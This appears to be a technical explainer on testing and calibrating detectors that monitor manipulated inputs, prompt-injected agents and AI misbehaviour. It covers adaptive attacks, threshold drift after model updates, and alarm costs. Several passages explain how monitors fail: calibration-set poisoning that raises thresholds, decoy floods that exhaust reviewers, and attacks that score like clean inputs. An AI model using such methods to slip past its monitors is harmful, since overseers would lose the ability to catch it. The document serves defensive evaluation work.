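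| Small photographs, 26 of 255 levels per value | 80% | 44% |
| Small photographs, 8 of 255 levels per value | 66% | 79% |

Feature squeezing was also among the 12, though by a smaller margin (67% against 54% on larger photographs). Most of the papers tested fixed attacks, then treated the results as covering every attack of the same size. Either their detectors contained an unnoticed breakthrough in classification or the claims were wrong. Stronger attacks later broke several of the detectors.

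### What the argument leaves out

The comparison is not a reason to doubt strong claims about a detector that has a second source of information. Suppose a monitor reads an invoice and also looks up the supplier's account number in a record that the forger cannot change. Tramèr's construction would turn this monitor into a classifier with access to the same record. That classifier could identify the right account number by looking it up, so a strong claim about the monitor does not imply an implausibly good classifier.

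The proof also needs a measure of distance under which two changes of a given size combine into a change at most twice that size. Tramèr points out that printed patches do not meet this requirement, because people measure a patch by the size of a single altered region. Two patches in opposite corners of a picture do not make one patch of twice the size.

The argument applies to text in some cases. The number of replaced words is a proper distance, so if a monitor reliably detects changes to any ten words, a classifier exists that withstands changes to any five. But a prompt injection may be a page long, and no useful $\varepsilon$ describes it. The argument also doesn't show that detection is useless against attackers who don't try to evade it. In the 2017 re-test, one detector caught 98.5% of such attacks.

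### Certified guarantees from random noise

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a stated size will alter the model's label, so it covers even untested attacks up to that size. Certified results agree closely with Tramèr's reduction. One certified classifier was provably right on 39% of small photographs for changes of up to 4 brightness levels. By the reduction, a detector should get the same score at 8 levels, and other researchers' certified detector reached 37%.

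Randomised smoothing is a common way to obtain a certificate. It starts from an ordinary classifier $f$ and adds random noise to many copies of the image. The noise in each brightness value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier returns the label that $f$ gives most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The label then stays the same for every change with a total distance smaller than

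$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ is about −1.28, so $R = \frac{0.5}{2} \times (1.28 + 1.28)$, or about 0.64.

The guarantee holds because a noisy copy of the original image could almost as easily have come from a slightly altered version, so noisy copies of the two images must receive similar labels. In the example, a change of 0.3 can at worst lower the leading label's probability from 90% to 75% and raise the runner-up's from 10% to 25%. At a change of 0.64, both could reach 50%, so the guarantee no longer holds.

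A distance of 0.64, spread evenly over a small colour photograph, changes each colour value by only about 3 of 255 levels. More noise would increase the radius if the probabilities stayed the same, but it also makes the image harder to recognise, so $p_A$ tends to fall.

The developer cannot compute $p_A$ exactly, so they estimate a cautious lower limit from samples. If all of 1,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the developer can be 99.9% confident that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.2 with the same noise. Labelling 100,000 copies extends the radius only to about 1.9.

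Tramèr notes that a certificate can also serve as a detector if the system rejects every image it cannot certify. This will reject some clean images too, and each of these is a false alarm.

### Why a forged document is out of reach

Randomised smoothing guarantees that the label will not change, which is desirable when somebody adjusts pixels by a few levels. But when a thief replaces the account number on an invoice, the monitor should change its verdict. The numerical distance between account numbers is not useful, because two numbers that differ by 1 in the last digit may belong to different people. The guarantee also covers only how the model reads the input, so it offers no protection when the monitor reads a forged number correctly.

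Some certificates for text count changed words instead of measuring distance. In one approach, the monitor judges many copies of a text, each showing only $k$ of its $n$ words, chosen at random. If an attacker replaces $d$ words, the share of copies that show none of the replaced words is

$$\binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If a text has 100 words, each copy shows 10 of them, and an attacker replaces 3, about 73% of the copies show none of the replaced words. The attacker can therefore influence at most about 27% of the copies. If the monitor approves 78% of the copies, it will still approve more than half after any replacement of three words, so the majority verdict stands.

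This may suit a filter for abusive comments, where fragments of a text can still convey its tone. With an invoice, each copy would have only a 10% chance of showing the account number, so the monitor could seldom check it. The certificate would also guarantee that an approval stands when any three words are replaced, which is a fault in a payment monitor because one of those words could be the account number.

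The jailbreak filter that checks shortened versions of a prompt is guaranteed to flag any harmful request it recognises, even if someone appends up to $d$ tokens to the request, because deleting those tokens restores the original. The guarantee does not cover the fluent jailbreaks that Pratap and colleagues used against the filter, because those contain no added string to delete.

### Testing against fixed, transferred and adaptive attacks

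Certificates don't cover most of what a monitor reads, so developers have to test their detectors. The 2017 re-test suggests testing in stages, against attackers who know progressively more about the detector.

| Stage | What the attacker has | What a low miss rate supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | A collection of known attacks, chosen without regard to the detector | The detector catches those attacks |
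| Transferred attacks | A similar detector to practise on, but not the one in use | The detector catches attackers who practise elsewhere |
| Adaptive attacks | The detector itself, and the rule that turns its score into an alarm | The detector withstands this attacker at this level of effort |

A detector that fails the first stage needs no further testing. Passing it means little if the attacks are weak, so Carlini and Wagner recommend using the strongest known attacks. They also ask developers to show that attackers who know about the defence still fail, and to publish their code so that others can try to defeat the detector. Seven of the ten detectors had no public code.

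Testers should set the detector's threshold on clean data that they do not use again, and keep it the same in all three stages. They should count an attack as a success only if it gets past the detector and the monitor still returns the wrong verdict, because an input that no longer misleads the monitor does no damage.

Comparing the stages helps reveal a weak test. Someone with full knowledge of the detector could always reuse the transferred attacks, so an adaptive attack that succeeds less often than a transferred one was too weak to test the detector properly. Where the attacks are small numerical changes, testers can also use Tramèr's comparison to check whether any classifier does as well at half the distance.

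### Leaving out some kinds of attack

A detector trained on every type of attack in the test may recognise only those types. Testers can check this by removing one type from the training data and measuring the miss rate on it, then repeating this for each of the others. For an invoice monitor, they might train the detector on planted commands and fake security notices, then test it on false claims of approval.

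Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *AutoMonitor-Bench* with monitors that look for misbehaviour by AI models. They trained a small open model on up to 153,581 examples of good behaviour and fairly obvious misbehaviour, then tested it on subtler misbehaviour. The training helped mostly with misbehaviour resembling the training examples and did not reliably help with unfamiliar strategies. The experiment concerns bad actions rather than manipulated records, but a detector of planted text could easily have the same limitation.

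### Clean data of several kinds

Their benchmark is also useful for measuring false alarms, because each of its 1,505 examples of misbehaviour has a harmless counterpart from the same task. A monitor that reacts to the subject of a task will flag both, which raises its false alarm rate. Across 22 models, Yang and colleagues found that monitors with fewer misses generally raised more false alarms.

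For invoices, the honest counterpart of a planted command might be an e-mail that contains a legitimate instruction, such as a request to quote a reference number. Testers should also include new suppliers, foreign languages, very long documents and genuine changes of bank details, and report a separate false alarm rate for each kind. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 9 of 900 ordinary invoices and 30 of 100 foreign-language ones. Its overall false alarm rate is 3.9%, but its rate for foreign-language invoices is 30%.

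Carlini and Wagner advise developers to report at least the share of attacks caught at a false alarm rate of 1%. They also warn against relying on a single dataset, since a detector may depend on a feature specific to that dataset, as the one that depended on black borders did.

### Repeated runs and intervals

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty about a detector's miss rate. If a detector misses 5 of 100 manipulated e-mails, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 11%. With 50 misses in 1,000, the interval narrows to about 4% to 7%. Even a detector that misses none of 100 could have a true miss rate of 3%, since that rate would produce a perfect score about one time in twenty.

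Automated attacks also vary by chance and may succeed on one run and fail on the next, so testers should run each attack several times. Because some inputs are easier to attack than others, three runs on 100 inputs provide less information than 300 independent trials. At the average correlation of 0.62 between runs in the seven-safeguard study, they are equivalent to about 134 independent trials.

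Average success rates can also understate the danger, since an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a single run succeeds against a given input 20% of the time and runs are independent, at least one of five will succeed 67% of the time. A test report should give both the average success rate and the share of inputs on which at least one run succeeded, along with the number of attempts allowed.

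None of these intervals accounts for the choice of attacks. In November, the UK AI Security Institute's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reported that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them. The underlying paper, *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins and colleagues, 2026), used a monitor that OpenAI had previously run in production and kept the tasks the same throughout. All the attacks were developed against stand-in monitors and then transferred to this one.

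Griffin and colleagues also found that invented attacks can contain clues that affect the monitor's judgement. In some transcripts, the agent reasoned about a "side task" that did not appear in the instructions the monitor could see. A real attack might lack such a clue, so a monitor could do better in the test than in use. The researchers conclude that a measured miss rate is evidence about deployment only if the testers can explain why their attacks resemble real ones, and they consider it an open problem how to do so convincingly.

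## When should a detector's score raise an alarm?

Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on how common manipulated inputs are, as well as on the detector's error rates. Suppose a detector scans a million invoice e-mails, of which 100 are manipulated. If it catches 90% of the manipulated e-mails and raises false alarms on 1% of the 999,900 clean ones, it produces 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true.

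The share of alarms that are true is the detector's precision. If $\pi$ is the share of inputs that are manipulated, $t$ the share of these that the detector catches, and $f$ the false alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

When $\pi$ is tiny, the false alarm rate matters far more than the catch rate. Catching all 100 manipulated e-mails instead of 90 would add ten true alarms. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.01% would remove about 9,900 false ones, and about half of the remaining alarms would be true. This assumes the detector still catches 90% at the stricter threshold, but real detectors usually catch fewer.

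Most published tests contain a much higher share of attacks than a company would see. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. By the formula above, its precision would be about 80% in a test where half the sessions were attacked.

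Precision also depends on the kind of clean input. When Abbasi and colleagues changed only the proportion of harmless sessions that resembled attacks, precision at the 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a study of agents that fail at their tasks, therefore recommends choosing a threshold based on the number of alerts a team can handle, not the precision measured in a test.

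### Many chances for a false alarm

A monitor that checks an agent after every step can raise a false alarm at any of them. If each of $n$ steps has a false alarm rate $p$ and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in the task is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each step has a 1% chance of a false alarm and steps are independent, a 50-step task has a 39.5% chance of at least one. Steps in the same task are seldom independent, since one odd supplier name might raise the score of all 50. The probability could therefore be anywhere from 1%, if a false alarm on one step always comes with false alarms on all the others, to 50%, if no task has more than one.

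If steps were independent, the company would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per step to limit false alarms to 1% of tasks. It can avoid assuming independence by recording the highest score in each clean task and setting the threshold from those maxima. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for models that control robots.

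### How a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 caught nothing

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested monitors that read a model's activations, using thresholds fixed before the test. In one experiment, an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B read a planted instruction, and the monitors predicted whether it would carry the instruction out. The agent attempted each case ten times. An alarm counted as false if the agent did not carry out the instruction in that attempt.

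One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for ranking individual attempts. At the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. At the 10% threshold, it caught four.

These results are compatible because AUROC depends on every pair of safe and unsafe attempts, while a strict threshold depends only on the highest-scoring safe ones. If eight of 100 safe attempts score above all ten unsafe ones and the other 92 score below them, the AUROC is 0.92. But a threshold that allows five false alarms is higher than every unsafe score, so the monitor catches none of the unsafe attempts. In Gao's experiment, the thresholds also came from the highest-scoring safe attempt in each case, which made them stricter than thresholds for single attempts.

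Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% (14 and 15 of 75 cases), although their thresholds were meant to allow 10%. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The two sets involved different user tasks, and safe attempts evidently tended to score higher in the test set. False alarm rates also varied by type of task. At the 5% setting, a monitor that read the visible text had a false alarm rate of 2.7% overall, but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack.

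Gao labels the evidence insufficient because there were fewer than the 40 positive cases he had required. The ten attempts are also a stress test and don't represent an agent that runs once. Monitors did better in two other experiments, one on recognising high-stakes requests and one on predicting refusals. With thresholds intended to give a 5% false alarm rate, the monitors that combined text and activations caught 64% and 72% of positive cases, with actual false alarm rates of 0.7% and 2.4%.

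### Setting a threshold from clean scores

Conformal calibration sets a threshold from recent clean scores without assuming that they follow a particular distribution. Suppose a company has scores for 999 clean e-mails and raises an alarm whenever a new score exceeds the tenth highest. If the new e-mail is clean and comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands in one of the top ten, so the probability is 1%. In general, with $n$ clean scores and a target rate $\alpha$, the company uses the $k$th highest score, where $k$ is the largest whole number that satisfies

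$$\frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

*ConformalGuard* (2026) compared conformal calibration with other ways of calibrating language models that classify inputs, for example as phishing or safe. With a target of 1%, the other methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, while conformal calibration stayed within it. The test inputs came from the same distribution as the calibration data, as conformal calibration requires.

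The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 999 e-mails, the true rate could easily be 0.5% or 1.5%. Gao uses a stricter version that gives 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than the target. Even if the company uses the highest clean score as its threshold, it then needs enough independent clean cases $m$ that

$$(1-\alpha)^m \le 0.05.$$

This takes 59 clean cases for a 5% target, 299 for 1%, and nearly 30,000 for the 0.01% rate in the opening example. In another of Gao's experiments, only 23 clean cases were available, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. He rightly does not count the lack of false alarms as a success.

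A monitor can also fail to raise alerts because its scores are too coarse. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), 25 of 48 monitor runs raised no alerts at a target of 10% false alarms. In those runs, so many successful tasks had reached the highest risk level that alerting even at that level alone would have exceeded the target.

Conformal calibration limits false alarms but not misses, because the ranking argument applies only to inputs from the clean distribution, and an attacker can choose inputs that score low.

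### When the model changes but the threshold stays

A threshold becomes less useful when clean inputs start to score differently, for instance because the company takes on foreign suppliers, or when attackers learn which texts get through. Sometimes no new threshold can help, because the detector's scores no longer separate manipulated inputs from clean ones. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on one benchmark and found that they ranked agent sessions from another no better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

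Updating the underlying model can change every score, since a probe's score is computed from that model's representations. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, then tested the probes again after routine updates to the models, without retraining them. Fine-tuning reduced the probes' AUROC by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of tests, while quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did so in only 0.8% to 3.3%.

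A small drop in AUROC can accompany a larger drop in detection at a strict threshold. For probes that recognised high-stakes requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.014 across all model updates, but the median share of those requests caught at a 1% false alarm rate fell by almost 12 percentage points. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still present but in a different direction.

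In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set a probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept both the probe and the threshold fixed when they switched to a newer version of the model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 tests and fell by more than half in one, although AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. In the test where it fell by more than half, the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also dropped, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

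A uniform shift in the scores can produce changes of this size. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and manipulated scores have mean 3 and the same spread. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of clean inputs and catches 75% of manipulated ones. Moving all the scores has these effects:

| Change in every score | False alarm rate | Manipulated inputs caught | AUROC |
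|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Up by 1.3 | 15% | 98% | 0.98 |
| Down by 1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.98 |

The scores are in the same order in every row, so AUROC cannot reveal the change. In the real updates, the spread of the scores often changed too. Shire and Kim could explain most changes in the false alarm rate using the new mean and spread of the harmless scores.

Eight of the ten increases came from a group of nine tests in which most updates turned a base model into an instruction-following one. Increases were rarer in the other group, but its prompts also had a different format, so the type of update may not explain the difference.

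### Re-setting a threshold safely

A company can correct the false alarm rate by running stored clean prompts through the updated model and computing a new threshold. In Shire and Kim's first nine tests, this brought the average rate to within 2% of its target (for example, 1.02% instead of 1%) without any new labels. A new threshold cannot restore detection ability lost in the update.

Repairing the representations instead gives a less reliable false alarm rate. Duan mapped the updated model's activations back onto the old model's and, judged by AUROC, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Shire and Kim found that such mappings preserved AUROC, but the false alarm rate at the old threshold was often off by a factor of more than 1.5 in either direction.

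An attacker could raise the threshold by tampering with the stored prompts used to set it. With 1,000 clean prompts and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is close to the tenth-highest score. If someone replaces ten of the prompts with harmful ones that score higher than all the others, the threshold rises above the score of every remaining clean prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probe then flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The attacker would need write access to the stored prompts, and the experiment does not show that anyone has it in practice.

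Calibrating on live traffic avoids relying on old examples, but it lets anyone who can send inputs influence the threshold. Even an ordinary change in traffic can cause the detector to miss harmful prompts. When the share of harmful prompts rose from 1% before an update to 5% after it, a method that kept the same share of traffic above the threshold caught only 20% to 32% of harmful prompts. A calibration set should therefore be recent enough to resemble current inputs, but people need to check it before the company uses it.

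### Different verdicts on the same input

Verdicts can vary even when nobody changes the model. Computers round numbers during calculation, and the rounding can depend on the precision they use and on how many inputs they process together. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) varied both for three open models and compared the same probes' verdicts on the same examples.

Between runs, 0.076% of verdicts changed for probes that read the prompt. For probes that read the twentieth token of the model's answer, 2.76% changed, mainly because rounding had led the model to write different text. Among these, 12.9% of verdicts changed when the text differed, compared with about 0.15% when it matched. None of 201,960 verdicts changed when the models used 32-bit numbers and only the number of inputs processed together varied.

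Some of these changes corrected a verdict and others introduced an error, so most of them cancelled out in overall accuracy. At the twentieth token, accuracy shifted by an average of 0.31 percentage points, about a ninth of the share of verdicts that changed. The probes classified film reviews and spam messages, so the rates may differ for a security monitor with a strict threshold. Still, a company that wants to reproduce an alarm should save the text the probe read rather than ask the model to write its answer again.

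### Detecting a change in the scores

A company can look for a change in the distribution of recent scores without knowing which inputs are manipulated. One method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the share of scores below each possible value $x$ in a recent window with the share in a clean reference set:

$$D = \max_x |F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{clean}}(x)|.$$

If 95% of clean scores are below 0.5 but only 70% of recent ones are, $D$ is at least 0.25. The company investigates when $D$ exceeds a threshold.

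Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, ran this test on four safety classifiers. The test detected large artificial changes, from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, in 86.8% of 800 trials. Leong also tested attacks on the classifier DeBERTa, using 22 harmful prompts altered so that DeBERTa scored them as safe. Monitoring DeBERTa's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 settings, because the altered prompts scored like harmless ones.

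Another classifier, Llama Guard, gave the same prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for its clean reference prompts. Monitoring its scores revealed the change in 14 of the 40 settings. This supports monitoring a classifier that the attacker has not targeted, but 14/40 is not a reliable estimate of the detection rate, because all the settings reused the same 22 prompts and the test software had cut the altered part off four of them.

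A shift test is useful against campaigns but not against isolated forgeries. In Leong's simulation, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needed about 20% of inputs to be shifted before it detected the change at least 80% of the time. CUSUM, the running total of suspicion described earlier, needed only 4%, but took about 930 inputs. Both percentages are far above the 0.01% of e-mails that are manipulated in the opening example. Variety among harmless inputs also causes alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, the test's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

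### Between ignoring and blocking

An alarm that is probably false can still justify a cheap response. If each manipulated e-mail in the opening example would cost the company 4,000 euros, the detector's 90 true alarms could save 360,000 euros. A phone call to the supplier costs 5 euros and always reveals the fraud, while wrongly blocking a payment costs 100 euros. Calling about all 10,089 alarms costs about 50,000 euros, so it is worthwhile even though more than 99% of them are false. Blocking every flagged payment costs about a million euros in false alarms, which is more than it could save.

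The company could therefore use a low threshold for calls and a much higher one for blocking. In general, if $q$ is the probability that a flagged input is manipulated, $L$ the loss that a response would prevent, and $C$ its cost for an honest input, the response is worthwhile when

$$qL > (1-q)C.$$

The probability $q$ has to reflect how rare manipulation is, so a detector's raw score of 0.9 cannot stand in for it.

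Another intermediate response is to send flagged inputs to a second check that uses more compute, as in Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier. If the second check also catches 90% of attacks and has a false alarm rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the detector's, it reduces the 10,089 alarms to 81 true and about 100 false ones. Only about 1% of the e-mails need the second check, but it misses nine of the 90 attacks the detector caught. If both checks flag the same honest e-mails, many more false alarms will remain.

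Checking another source, such as the record of earlier payments, can resolve doubts that rereading the e-mail cannot. If the company calls the supplier, it should use a phone number it already has, because a forger would have supplied the one in the e-mail.

Some inputs need further checking because the detector cannot classify them as safe or unsafe. Leong describes a conformal method that lists every label consistent with the calibration data. If the list contains both "safe" and "unsafe", or neither, the system abstains and can pass the input on. Inputs with missing scores should also be passed on. When Leong limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens, none returned a valid score in 100 attempts, and the software gave the empty answers a default score.

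Human review is the most flexible response. Abbasi and colleagues consider alerts that send finished agent sessions to an analyst. The analyst can discover that an agent was hijacked, but too late to stop it from sending money. A company can review reversible actions afterwards, but it needs to hold a bank transfer until someone has checked it.

### How attackers can exploit false alarms

An attacker can cause alarms to use up the reviewers' time. Suppose reviewers can examine 200 alarms a day and normally receive 190. An attacker sends one forged invoice and 1,800 harmless e-mails written to look suspicious. If all of these raise alarms and reviewers choose at random, they have only about a 10% chance of examining the forgery. Reviewing the highest scores first may not help, because the decoys could score higher than the forgery. *Back to Basics* (2026) warns monitors of the same problem.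 Its instructions describe a system that audits only the most suspicious 1% of cases, so every honest case among them uses up a review that could have stopped an attack.

The company must also decide what happens to payments when nobody has time to review their alarms. If it releases them after a day, the forgery goes through, but if it keeps them on hold, the flood becomes a block-good attack. Some of the attacks in Abbasi and colleagues' data aimed only to stop an agent from completing its task, and blocking the task on every alarm would let such attacks succeed.

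Decoys can also weaken the detector later. Because they are harmless, reviewers may correctly label them clean and add them to the calibration set. Their high scores would then raise the next threshold, much as the poisoned prompts did in Shire and Kim's experiment, and future forgeries could pass without an alarm.

Grouping alarms by sender makes flooding harder, because a thousand similar e-mails from one account take up only one place in the queue. Limiting how many examples each sender can add to the calibration set reduces how much decoys can shift the threshold. Both measures are weaker against an attacker with many accounts, so the company should also reserve some reviews for large payments and randomly chosen ones, whether or not they raised an alarm.
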